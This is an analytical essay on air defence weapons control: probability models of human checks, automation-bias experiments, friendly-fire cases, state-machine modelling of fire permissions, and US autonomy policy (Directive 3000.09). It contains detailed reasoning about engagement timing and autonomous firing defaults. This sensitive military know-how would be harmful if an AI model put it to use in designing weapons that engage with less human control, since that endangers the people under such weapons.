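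The Americans are right about the button, but a person who decides in advance has not seen the aircraft, and any mistake applies to every engagement that follows. Suppose a crew judges the conduct of 50 harmless aircraft one by one, with a 2% chance each time of wrongly finding a threat. On average it misjudges one aircraft, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If a higher authority instead decides once for all 50, with the same 2% chance of being wrong, the average is still one misjudged aircraft, but there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance that all 50 become permitted targets. A crew that can still refuse to fire may notice after the first few that something is wrong.

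### Multiplying the checks

The value of a check depends on how many errors it stops that the earlier checks did not. Suppose the software labels one friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile. An operator reviews the label and lets 20% of these errors through, and headquarters lets through 10% of those that reach it. The chance of a wrong engagement on one friendly flight is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. In general,

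*P* = *e* × *c*₁ × *c*₂ × …

where *e* is the chance of the original error and each *c* is the chance that a check passes the error, given that every earlier check has passed it. Without the headquarters check, the risk is 1 in 500, ten times as high.

But headquarters may have no radar of its own and may see the same faulty label on another screen. If headquarters misses 90% of the errors that reach it, the risk with the check is about 1 in 556. Removing the check raises that to 1 in 500, an increase of only 11%.

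The condition about earlier checks matters because a check can look much better when tested alone. Suppose 80 of 100 mislabelled aircraft are obvious mistakes that both the operator and headquarters would catch. The other 20 look hostile on every screen, so the operator catches none of them and headquarters catches two. Tested alone, headquarters catches 82 of the 100. In a real engagement, it sees only the 20 that got past the operator and catches two.

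The superior who approved the Vincennes's shot relied on the crew's mistaken label, so his approval was probably close to a check that passes 90%. The coordination centre that the Iranian operator failed to reach before firing on flight 752 might have been a much better check, if it could compare his track with those from other radars.

Turning an approval into a veto has an intermediate effect. If headquarters has time to review only half the tracks, and misses 10% of the errors in those it reviews, it lets through 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of all errors. Decentralising would then raise the risk from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 900.

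The step from tight to free changes *e* instead. Under weapons tight, the dangerous error is labelling a friend hostile, which happens to one friendly aircraft in 100 here. Weapons free also permits fire at unknown tracks, so friends labelled unknown are exposed too. In the earlier example, three friends in 30 were unknown, which raises the number exposed from one in 100 to 11 in 100. If the later checks worked equally well on both kinds of error, the risk would rise elevenfold without anyone removing a check. The actual increase is probably smaller, because a sensible operator will hesitate more over an unknown track than over a hostile one. Still, this step may be among the most dangerous of the seven, even though it only partly fits the hypothesis.

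### Threats missed while waiting

Every check also takes time, and a real attacker gets closer while the crew waits. Suppose 1,000 friendly flights and 20 enemy missiles pass through the battery's area. Suppose also that waiting for headquarters makes the crew too late for 10% of the missiles, and that the other numbers stay the same.

| Headquarters check | Friendly aircraft wrongly engaged, on average | Missiles missed while waiting |
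|---|---|---|
| Independent, passes 10% of errors | 0.2 | 2 |
| Reads the same display, passes 90% | 1.8 | 2 |
| None | 2.0 | 0 |

Both versions of the check cause two missiles to be missed, but the independent one saves 1.8 friendly aircraft and the other saves 0.2. A commander who considers a missed missile as bad as a friendly aircraft shot down should drop both, although the independent check is almost worth keeping. With ten missiles instead of 20, the independent check is clearly worth keeping and the other still is not.

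Let *N* be the number of friendly flights, *M* the number of missiles and *m* the share of missiles missed because of the check. Let *a* and *h* be the shares of errors that the operator and headquarters pass, and let *A* and *S*, as before, be the harm of firing by mistake and of waiting by mistake. The check is worth keeping if

*N* *e* *a* (1 − *h*) *A* > *M* *m* *S*

In a heavy raid, *M* rises, and so does *m*, because requests queue at headquarters. This supports relaxing the settings under attack, but only if *h* stays the same. If crews also make more mistakes that an independent headquarters would catch, the left side rises too.

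### How often people catch the machine's mistakes

The pass rates above are invented. Experiments give some idea of real ones, though only for simple tasks.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then usually received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They did so 23% of the time.

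Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, and the results fit. The estimated chance of switching answers after the AI's advice was 19% among people least familiar with AI, 29% among those with middling familiarity, and 22% among those most familiar. But switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they had averaged just 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

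*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The test of automation bias used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets changed about 8% of their answers to match it, compared with 18% for the civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

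The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish this because the civilians answered three years earlier and came from nine countries, and the adjustment does not account for either factor.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that the cadets were just as averse to algorithms as the civilians. This figure is doubtful because it covers 1,592 civilian trials, about as many as there should have been easy rounds with AI advice of any kind (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560). If the figure is based on all of those rounds, it counts participants who were right from the start and kept their answer as rejecting good advice.

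The results give a rough estimate of how many machine errors a person would let through. A wrong label gets past someone who misreads the aircraft in the same way, or who reads it correctly but then defers to the machine. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easy rounds, 23% of wrong labels would match their own mistakes and another 8% would get through because they deferred, for a total of about 31%. For the civilians, who got 52% right, the total is about 66%. Removing the cadets' check would roughly triple the number of machine errors that get through, and removing the civilians' would raise it by half. In both groups, most of the errors that a person let through would come from misreading the aircraft rather than from deferring to the machine.

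Real crews may well let more errors through than the participants did. The advice in the study was wrong at random, whereas an aircraft that confuses a radar's software may confuse the operator too. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, while a Patriot operator usually sees the software's label first. And the advice was wrong half the time, which gave participants reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate.

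More accurate software can therefore improve safety by less than its accuracy suggests. If false hostile labels fall from 1% to 0.2%, but operators come to accept 60% of them instead of 20%, the 80% drop in false labels reduces the risk before any headquarters check by only 40%, from 0.2% to 0.12%.

These surveys also don't show how well people use a veto. They required an answer every time, which resembles semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the operator has to notice a mistake without a prompt. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments that tested this. Participants with very good but imperfect automation missed more problems when it failed to alert them, and also followed it when their training suggested it was wrong. This is some evidence that a veto is a weaker check than an approval for reasons besides the lack of time.

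Other evidence is more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's advice.

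An air defence crew has every incentive to identify aircraft correctly, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 still accepted a false label, after training that rewarded speed. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, whose cases include Army and Navy air defence, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors. They think training, design and procedures can reduce it.

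People can also turn a correct reading into a wrong one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the Vincennes as a case in which the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of an airliner. That overstates what the ship's computers got right, which was the aircraft's climb and its civilian code. But the crew did replace good data with bad, and a model in which people only remove errors leaves this out.

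### Organisations that run tight systems safely

Some researchers reject the idea that tight coupling must lead to accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous, fast-moving work with very few accidents, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. If a carrier can launch and land jets on a crowded deck day after day, a well-run battery should be able to operate safely at weapons free.

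Williams and Yampolskiy list the traits that the psychologist Karl Weick found in such organisations. These organisations put safety first, design their procedures carefully, build in redundancy, train continuously (often by simulation) and encourage vigilance. They also let people on the spot make decisions, while everyone shares the same goals. This last trait fits poorly with the hypothesis, which treats delegation to a battery as the loss of a check.

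Much of this fits the arithmetic above. Redundancy helps if it adds a check that fails independently of the others, and training helps if it lowers the share of errors that each person misses. Delegation makes sense when the person on the spot knows more, as a deck officer usually does about the deck. A battery crew may know more than headquarters if it can see the aircraft, but if it has only a track on a screen, headquarters probably knows more about where friendly aircraft are.

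Getting enough practice is a bigger difficulty. A carrier's crew handles real aircraft every day and soon finds out when a procedure doesn't work, but American Patriot batteries made only 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign. Simulation can provide the missing practice, but only if it includes cases in which the computer is wrong. Patriot crews got little practice at those cases before 2003.

Williams and Yampolskiy also describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering time. The weak points in a system's layers of safety will eventually line up, however many layers there are, but this may take far longer than anyone will operate the system. Suppose a battery has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrong engagement each day. Over a 40-day war the chance is 0.4%, and the battery will look very reliable. Over 20 years of daily patrols it is about 52%. High-reliability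 theorists could study the battery during the war and Perrow could study it over the 20 years, and both would describe it correctly.

### The Black Hawks over Iraq

Human checks can also weaken when nobody has changed a setting. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. An American AWACS radar aircraft was responsible for controlling both the fighters and the helicopters.

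Several checks should have prevented this. The pilots had a daily tasking order for the zone, but The National Interest's *Tragedy* reports that it contained no details of the helicopter flight, so the controller did not pass any on. The fighter pilots tried to identify the helicopters electronically and failed. According to TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, they reported this to the AWACS twice, and nobody told them that friendly helicopters were in the area. They then mistook the Black Hawks for Soviet-designed Iraqi Hind helicopters.

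The AWACS crew should have been an independent check, because it had information that the pilots lacked. The New York Times reported in July 1994, as quoted in US Deadly Events' *Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks, No. Iraq*, that some controllers knew the helicopters were American while others were clearing the fighters to attack. That information did not reach the people who needed it, so it did not prevent the attack.

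Scott Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel who had been a victim of friendly fire, attributed the shootdown to practical drift, the gradual move away from written procedure. Princeton University Press's description of his book, reprinted on Mediaplace's *Friendly Fire* page, calls the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization", so Snook's case doesn't fit entirely within either normal accident theory or high reliability theory.

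Drift from written procedures is a serious objection to judging a force by its settings. Suppose there are two checks, and each misses 10% of the errors that reach it when people follow the procedures. Then 1% of errors get past both. If drift raises each check's miss rate to 80%, 64% get past both, even though no setting has changed.

If drift has already stopped a check from working, changing a setting to remove that check will hardly affect the accident rate. A commander may then conclude that the check was never needed, when it might have been very useful if people had still been carrying it out as written.

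### Time that automation gives back

The last objection is that automation can loosen coupling by doing routine work faster. Horowitz and colleagues warn that automation can tighten coupling, but they also expect that it can give decision-makers more time in a crisis if it is used properly.

The earlier slack calculation supports them. Against a missile flying at 500 metres per second and detected at 30 km, a crew that needed headquarters' approval fired 20 seconds too late. Suppose software cuts identification from 20 seconds to two, and assigning and firing an interceptor from ten to five, while approval still takes 30. The whole sequence then takes 2 + 30 + 5 = 37 seconds. The last useful launch is at 40 seconds, so headquarters can approve the shot and the crew can still fire three seconds before the deadline.

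Sharing sensor data can add even more time. *JP 3-01* uses "launch on remote" for launching on data from another unit's sensor. If a distant radar picks up a missile flying at 250 metres per second at 30 km instead of 15, the battery gains 60 seconds, which turns a 30-second shortfall into 30 seconds of slack. A crew with more time may also be able to use "shoot-look-shoot", assessing the first interception before launching again. That assessment might save a friendly aircraft, but only if the first missile missed it.

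The gain depends on the mode of control. The faster software gives headquarters time to approve a launch where approval is required, but under decentralised control it halves the time for a veto. Before, a crew that fired as soon as it could gave headquarters ten seconds to object. With the faster software, the hostile label appears at two seconds and the launch comes at seven, so headquarters has five.

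The process may also save time by cutting the operator's own review of the evidence. If the operator used to stop 80% of the software's errors and no longer can, five times as many get through unless someone else catches them. Headquarters can make up for this only if it uses the extra seconds to consult something other than the software's label.

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported, with the highest confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the report and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, but he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, so another officer with the same doubts might have reported an attack.

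## How precisely the settings are defined for machines

Petrov doubted a warning that his computer had given its highest confidence rating. Software that controls a weapon, by contrast, can only apply the definitions it has, so a gap in a setting's definition matters more when software has to apply it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote their definitions for people, and they want commanders to follow the doctrine except when, in the commander's judgement, exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. Nobody can program that exception, because it covers situations that nobody foresaw.

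### What a complete order contains

An order to change a setting must specify six things before a machine can carry it out unaided. The table compares them with the published American definitions of weapons control status.

| Question | Published answer | What people now work out for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order the change? | The area air defence commander or a delegate | Whether the person giving the order is a current delegate |
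| Which area, weapons and targets does it cover? | A volume of airspace, a type of weapon and a class of target | Whose position counts, and at what moment |
| When does it start and end? | At stated times | What applies if the time runs out and no new order comes |
| What happens to engagements under way? | The status has no rule, though separate fire control orders do | Whether to stop a missile already in flight |
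| Which order wins if two apply? | The rules of engagement limit every status, but two overlapping statuses have no ranking | Which of the two the commander meant |
| What applies if contact is lost? | The existing status, rules of engagement and earlier directives | How long a silence has to last |

When a weapons control status applies only within an area, a programmer has to choose whether the aircraft's position at launch or at interception counts. Suppose a commander declares weapons free within 20 km of a battery and weapons tight beyond that. In the earlier example, an interceptor launched 30 seconds after detection, when the unknown aircraft was 22.5 km away, and met it at 15 km. The aircraft was in the weapons-tight area at launch and in the weapons-free area at interception. A cautious crew would instead wait ten seconds for the aircraft to cross the line before launching.

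Suppose the commander changes the whole area from free to tight while that interceptor is in the air. The change does not settle whether the crew must stop the missile, because it is neither an order to cease engagement nor an order to hold fire. The simplest rule for a machine is for the status to govern only launches, so a commander who also wants to stop missiles in flight must add an order to hold fire.

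Expiry also needs a rule. It is safer to let an expired status fall back only to one at least as strict. If weapons hold expired at 14:00 with no new order and the fallback was weapons tight, which the Joint Chiefs call the normal status, the weapon would become more permissive without anyone ordering it.

Where areas overlap, a rule that the stricter status applies is easy to program, but it would cancel every weapons free zone that the doctrine allows a commander to place inside a tight area. A rule that the smaller area's status applies would preserve those zones, but if a commander put a large area at hold in an emergency, the free zones inside it would stay free. When an engagement crosses a boundary between units, the Joint Chiefs normally give priority of fire to the threatened unit, which determines who shoots but not which status applies.

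Some of the missing answers belong in the area air defence plan. The Joint Chiefs' template for such a plan includes self-defence criteria and prepared responses to lost communications. Each plan covers one operation, so a manufacturer cannot build the answers into the weapon and has to leave fields for the staff to fill in. Somebody also has to enter the weapons control status, because American forces generally send it by voice and text chat, not over the data links that connect their computers.

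### The settings as a state machine

Engineers often describe a system with a few discrete settings as a state machine, which consists of a list of states the system can be in, a list of events that can happen to it, and a table that gives the next state for every pair of state and event. A coin-operated turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked, and two events, a coin and a push, so its table has four entries. A coin unlocks a locked turnstile, and a push through an unlocked one locks it again. A push on a locked turnstile changes nothing. The fourth entry, a coin dropped into a turnstile that is already unlocked, is easy to forget. If the designer leaves it out, one manufacturer's turnstile may simply keep the coin and another's may let a second person through.

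Three weapons control statuses, three warning conditions, three modes of control and two engagement modes give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 states. There are twelve events: an order for each of the three statuses, a declaration of each of the three warnings, an order for centralised or decentralised control, the loss or return of contact, and a switch to semi-automatic or automatic mode. The full table of states and events has 54 × 12 = 648 entries. Because the status and the warning may differ between aircraft and ballistic missiles, a battery that defends against both has 3² × 3² × 3 × 2 = 486 states.

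If a force follows the doctrine and ties no automatic action to a warning, the warning does not affect permission to fire, and the 54 states reduce to 18. But if a unit's standing procedure calls for weapons free on a red warning, the entries for "declare red" must change the weapons control status as well as the warning, and a designer must know the procedure to get them right.

One ambiguous state combines weapons hold, warning red, cut-off operation and semi-automatic mode. Suppose a hostile aircraft is heading for the airfield that the battery protects, and the battery has no right to fire in defence of others. A strict reading of the definitions forbids the battery to fire, because no order from "proper higher authority" can reach it. But a commander who has lost contact assumes "full responsibility for control of weapons and engagement of hostile targets", so he might conclude that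 he is now the proper authority. The strict reading is better, because the same sentence binds him to the existing status, and otherwise a broken radio would cancel weapons hold. Even so, two manufacturers could read that sentence differently, and one would build a battery that fires while the other would build one that doesn't.

A designer should forbid the combination of weapons free, warning white, cut-off operation and automatic mode, because it lets the software fire on any unknown track when an attack is improbable and headquarters cannot object. In the invented figures used earlier, one track in 1,000 was hostile under warning white, and one friendly aircraft in ten stayed unknown. The software would then be allowed to fire on about 100 friendly aircraft for every hostile one.

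Deleting this state from the list is not enough, because a battery can enter it without an order. A battery under decentralised control with the other three settings the same will enter it as soon as its communications fail. The designer has to make loss of contact lead to a different state, for example by switching the battery to semi-automatic mode at the same moment. That keeps the status the commander ordered and again requires the crew to approve each launch. But a launcher with no crew and no link to an operator cannot fire in semi-automatic mode.

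A smaller difficulty is that the Joint Chiefs' definition of cut-off operation covers how a battery enters it but not how it leaves when contact returns. A crew would ask headquarters whether to go back to requesting approval, but software needs either to remember its previous mode or to return to centralised control until someone orders otherwise.

### What translates into code

Rules about areas, times and speeds are easy to program, because a computer can compare a track's position with a boundary or its speed with a limit. A transponder check is almost as simple, if the program distinguishes between receiving no reply and never sending a challenge. The Patriot's 1987 software skipped any check it could not make, so a fault in the Patriot battery could remove an aircraft's protection.

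"Direct threat" is harder. For a ballistic missile, a computer can predict the point of impact from the trajectory and see whether the unit is near it. An aircraft can turn. The best the program can do is assume a straight course and calculate how closely the aircraft will pass:

miss distance = *R* × sin *θ*

Here *R* is the range and *θ* is the angle between the aircraft's course and the direct line to the battery. Suppose the program classifies any aircraft that will pass within 1 km as a direct threat. At a range of 20 km, an error of three degrees in the measured course changes the result by about 1 km, so the program could fail to classify an aircraft flying straight at the battery as a direct threat. Widening the limit to 3 km would solve that, but if friendly traffic is spread evenly across a 20 km front centred on the battery, the share classified as a direct threat would rise from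 10% to 30%. The calculation also gives the same result for an attacker and for a friendly pilot landing at the neighbouring airfield.

Hostile intent is the hardest term to translate into rules for a machine. A programmer could write a test for each of the four earlier examples from the Sanremo handbook, such as radar illumination or an unanswered warning, but the handbook treats them only as possible signs. Four yes-or-no indicators have 16 combinations, and someone would have to decide in advance which of them justify firing. Iran Air flight 655 showed at least two of the indicators, since it closed on the Vincennes and did not answer warnings. A rule that required two indicators would have permitted the shot, while one that required all four could miss an attacker who kept his radar off until the last moment.

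A language model could accept the rule in plain English, so no programmer would have to choose these thresholds. But the model would still apply some threshold between hostile and harmless, and the commander who wrote the rule could not read that threshold in the model. Outsiders also cannot check any software against the real rules, because many of them are secret. Firlej and Taeihagh name this as a limitation of their study of human control.

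Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagements. A computer could enforce this with a timer, much like the Patriot's override time, but a single minimum would not suit every target. In the earlier example of a missile flying at 500 metres per second, the crew had ten seconds to decide after allowing time for identification and firing. A legal minimum of 15 seconds would rule out that shot, so the law would need different values for different targets or an exception for self-defence.

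### Directives agreed in advance

Many of these decisions need more thought than people have time for during an engagement. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that people make them beforehand in an "advance control directive". It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. In the military version, people with the proper authority would agree explicitly on what an autonomous system may do, and investigators could later compare its actions with that agreement.

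Before the directive is written, Devitt wants commanders to spend a long time working with the system in simulations, exercises and trials, until they know how it behaves. She suggests slowing the simulation down for weapons that act faster than people can think, so that people can work through each decision, and speeding it up for a vessel that spends weeks crossing the ocean with little happening. A swarm's decisions would need to be broken into parts that a person can follow.

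This would help with the six questions, because people could decide the rules for expiry, overlap and lost contact without time pressure. But Devitt proposes only a method and leaves the specific legal and ethical limits to whoever writes each directive. She also accepts that a contract may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and she does not settle whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

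The medical comparison has a weakness too. A doctor reading a patient's directive can see that the patient never imagined the present situation. When a weapon carries out an advance control directive, nobody can notice such a gap unless an operator is still watching. The directive would therefore need a rule for cases it does not cover, such as requiring the weapon to stop and request instructions.

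### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, a Patriot is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and autonomous in automatic mode, even though its crew can stop it. The 2012 version referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so a computer cannot fill the role.

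Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Department exempts several groups, including supervised systems that target equipment rather than people and defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. This exemption covers much of air defence. Operators of a supervised system must be able to intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive doesn't specify how much time they must have to do so. A Patriot with its override time set to zero might not qualify, because its crew could not stop the first launch.

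Exempt weapons must still meet the design requirements. The interface must be easy for operators to understand, and it should show which actions they have to take and which the system will take. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A warning on the display that any ready launcher would fire might have prevented the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, if Hawley's account is right.

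These requirements are hard to test because the directive sets no maximum error rate or response time. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) also required "traceable" feedback, whereas the 2023 version requires it to be "transparent". Scharre (2023), in his comments on the new text, notes that deep neural networks often have problems with transparency.

A weapon must also complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Firlej and Taeihagh, who studied the 2012 version of this rule, see it as a form of direct human control because it brings the operator back in after the design is finished. But the rule works only if someone has turned those intentions into values that the weapon can check. It could not check an entry such as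 "near the airfield, until the raid is over."

The Department uses the language of state machines, defining an "operating state" as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status and a "state transition matrix" as describing the system's ability to move from one state to another. If a later software change adds or revises a state, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can require tests of that state. If it changes the matrix, the director may require new tests of the whole system. Adding a fourth weapons control status to the earlier model, for example, would raise the number of states from 54 to 72, with 18 new ones to test. The directive does not require the tested states to include orders from outside the weapon, such as the mode of control, so a designer could leave out some of the combinations that matter most.

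### When contact is lost

The 2023 directive has no separate rule for lost communications, and mentions "communications degradation" only as a possible cause of failure. The closest provision requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits to end it or request operator input. A weapon with no link cannot request input, so it must stop. If it can complete the engagement within its limits, the directive lets it continue without contact. The Department adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so a manufacturer whose weapons always stopped when they lost contact would exceed what the policy requires.

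American doctrine for crewed batteries concerns the link between a battery and its headquarters. A battery that loses this link is in cut-off operation, but its own operators are still at their consoles. In automatic mode, the software can still prompt them, and they can still veto a launch. When an uncrewed launcher loses its link to its operators, no one is left who can answer a prompt or veto a launch.

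Losing contact also gives the crewed battery's commander more authority, because he no longer has to ask for approval, while the uncrewed weapon only keeps the permissions it already had. Suppose both are at weapons free until 14:30 and lose contact at 14:00. At 14:10 four unidentified aircraft approach from enemy territory. The commander may remember that a friendly patrol is due back and hold his fire, but the uncrewed weapon will treat the aircraft as permitted targets unless somebody entered the patrol's return beforehand.

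Discretion can also do harm. The Iranian operator fired on flight 752 without approval. Software that required electronic approval before launch would have prevented this, however threatening the track looked.

The default also affects what an enemy gains from jamming. Jamming disarms weapons that stop when they lose contact, but it leaves those that carry on firing without human supervision. The Pentagon has a strong reason to prefer weapons that carry on. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office rewrote the directive argues that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because jamming can disrupt remotely piloted ones. According to another War on the Rocks article, American forces will probably need autonomous weapons in the Indo-Pacific because they may have to fight there without reliable communications.

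A permission that expires unless someone renews it would reduce both problems. Computer networks use a similar mechanism, called a lease. If headquarters renews a ten-minute permission every two minutes, a weapon that loses contact can keep firing for eight to ten minutes. A short burst of jamming would not disarm it, and after ten minutes headquarters would know that it had stopped, even without hearing from it. Commanders could allow longer leases against ballistic missiles than against aircraft, since there are fewer friendly objects to hit by mistake.

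### A policy under revision

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version. In May the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told senators that the policy "absolutely needs updating" and would change more often in future, as reported in Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

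Congress may put some of the rules into law. On 10 June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility but largely supports the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set design and safety requirements. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS) reports that some Democrats fear the administration's revision will weaken safety procedures and human input.

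What counts as the weapon is also disputed. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), a summary of the CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, says the directive defines autonomy by what the munition does. Bondar and Mande argue that the software which combines sensor data, assigns targets and sequences the firing of many platforms is already selecting and engaging targets in practice. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat that whole chain as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update.

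Bondar and Mande's argument fits air defence well, because a Patriot battalion's computer can choose a battery and order it to fire. But the wider boundary makes testing much harder. Six batteries with 54 states each have 54⁶, or about 25 billion, joint states. That is too many to test one by one, so engineers would have to write rules that must hold in every state, such as "no automatic fire on unknown tracks while cut off", and check the software against them.

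Allied standards are less specific than the American directive. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the international talks on autonomous weapons, but Australia did not join them. A programmer could not work out a time limit, an area or a lost-contact default from any of these phrases.

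## How a setting is reversed

A commander who moves a force from weapons free back to weapons tight withdraws the permission to fire on unknown aircraft. To stop an engagement already under way or a missile in the air, the commander must also issue a fire control order.

### Engage, cease engagement and hold fire

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list three main fire control orders. "Engage" directs or authorises a unit to fire on a designated target. The other two, described earlier, stop an engagement. "Cease engagement", which the Joint Chiefs also call "cease fire", lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" requires crews to stop those too if they can.

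The names are easy to confuse. Read literally, "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue, though it may sound like the strongest of the three. An officer might shout it on learning that a missile is chasing a friendly jet, and the order would still allow the missile to continue. "Hold fire" also sounds like "weapons hold", a lasting status that has no effect on missiles in flight.

A stricter status may not cancel an engagement order that a unit already has. Suppose a sector headquarters orders a battery to engage an aircraft, and a few seconds later the area air defence commander puts the whole area at weapons hold. Under weapons hold, a unit may still fire if higher authority has ordered it to, and the battery already has such an order. To be sure of stopping the shot, someone has to order "cease engagement" for that track.

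The scope of an order to hold fire is also unclear. The Joint Chiefs tie "cease engagement" to a designated target but mention no target when they define "hold fire", so a crew might take it to cover every target. By contrast, *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a US military standard for the symbols on air defence displays, applies hold fire to a single track. During a raid, a crew that stops all fire to save one friendly aircraft may let enemy missiles through.

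The display standard also has separate symbols for "cease engage" and "cease fire", which the Joint Chiefs treat as one order. Under the standard, either an operator or the software can impose hold fire on a track, so the software can stop an engagement without a person.

### Stopping a missile after launch

Whether a crew can stop a weapon after launch depends mainly on what the weapon still needs from its launcher. The Joint Chiefs do not specify which weapons can be stopped in their definition of "hold fire".

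| Type of weapon | What it needs after launch | Can the crew stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Command-guided missile, such as the Tor-M1's | Steering commands from the launcher | Usually, by cutting off the guidance |
| Semi-active missile, such as most versions of the US Navy's SM-2 | A radar on the ship to light up the target for the final approach | Usually, by switching off that radar or turning it away |
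| Active missile, such as the PAC-3 | Nothing, once its own radar has found the target | Only if it can receive an order to abort or destroy itself |
| Shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile, such as the Stinger | Nothing | No |
| Gun rounds, such as those of the Phalanx | Nothing | No, though the crew can stop firing more |

In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea targeted an American MQ-9 drone by mistake. According to Business Insider, the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The malfunction spared the drone, as an order to hold fire would have.

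Even where the crew can stop a missile, there is little time to do so. In the earlier example, the interceptor flew for 30 seconds. A crew that notices its mistake ten seconds after launch has 20 seconds to act. If headquarters notices instead, its order has to reach the crew, and the crew has to act on it, within those 20 seconds.

### Firing under a withdrawn permission

A change of status also takes time to reach the units. Suppose a commander orders a return from weapons free to weapons tight at noon, and the order takes 40 seconds to reach every unit. The last battery to receive it is in automatic mode. Its software launches ten seconds after it labels a track unknown, checking the status just before launch.

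That battery remains at weapons free until 12:00:40. If a friendly aircraft appears and the software labels it unknown at 12:00:05, the missile launches at 12:00:15, even though the commander has already withdrawn permission to fire. The same can happen to any aircraft that the software labels unknown in the first 30 seconds after noon. An aircraft labelled at 12:00:35 is safe because the new status arrives before the launch.

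If *D* is the delay in seconds before the order arrives and *T* is the time from label to launch, the dangerous period lasts

*D* − *T*

seconds, or zero if *T* is at least as long as *D*. A slower weapon is therefore easier to call back. With the Patriot's longest override time, 30 seconds, the period shrinks to ten seconds, although the same wait would use up slack against a real missile. If the software checks the status only when it labels the track, the dangerous period is the full 40 seconds, whatever the value of *T*. The last launch could then come at 12:00:50 and, after a 30-second flight, the last hit at 12:01:20.

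Friendly pilots who learn of a change to weapons tight before the batteries do may fly into range of a crew that is still at weapons free. It is safer to tell the pilots after the batteries have tightened, and to clear the pilots out of the area before the batteries loosen. A commander can also set a later start time so that every unit has the order before it takes effect, but if an order for weapons tight is issued at noon and starts at 12:05, weapons free lasts five minutes longer.

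Delay in sending the order is usually a smaller problem than delay in deciding to give it. Suppose there are ten batteries, and the order reaches the first after four seconds, the second after eight, and so on up to 40. Together, the batteries spend 220 seconds at weapons free after the commander withdraws it. If the commander waits ten minutes longer than necessary to give the order, they spend another 6,000 seconds at that setting, about 27 times as much.

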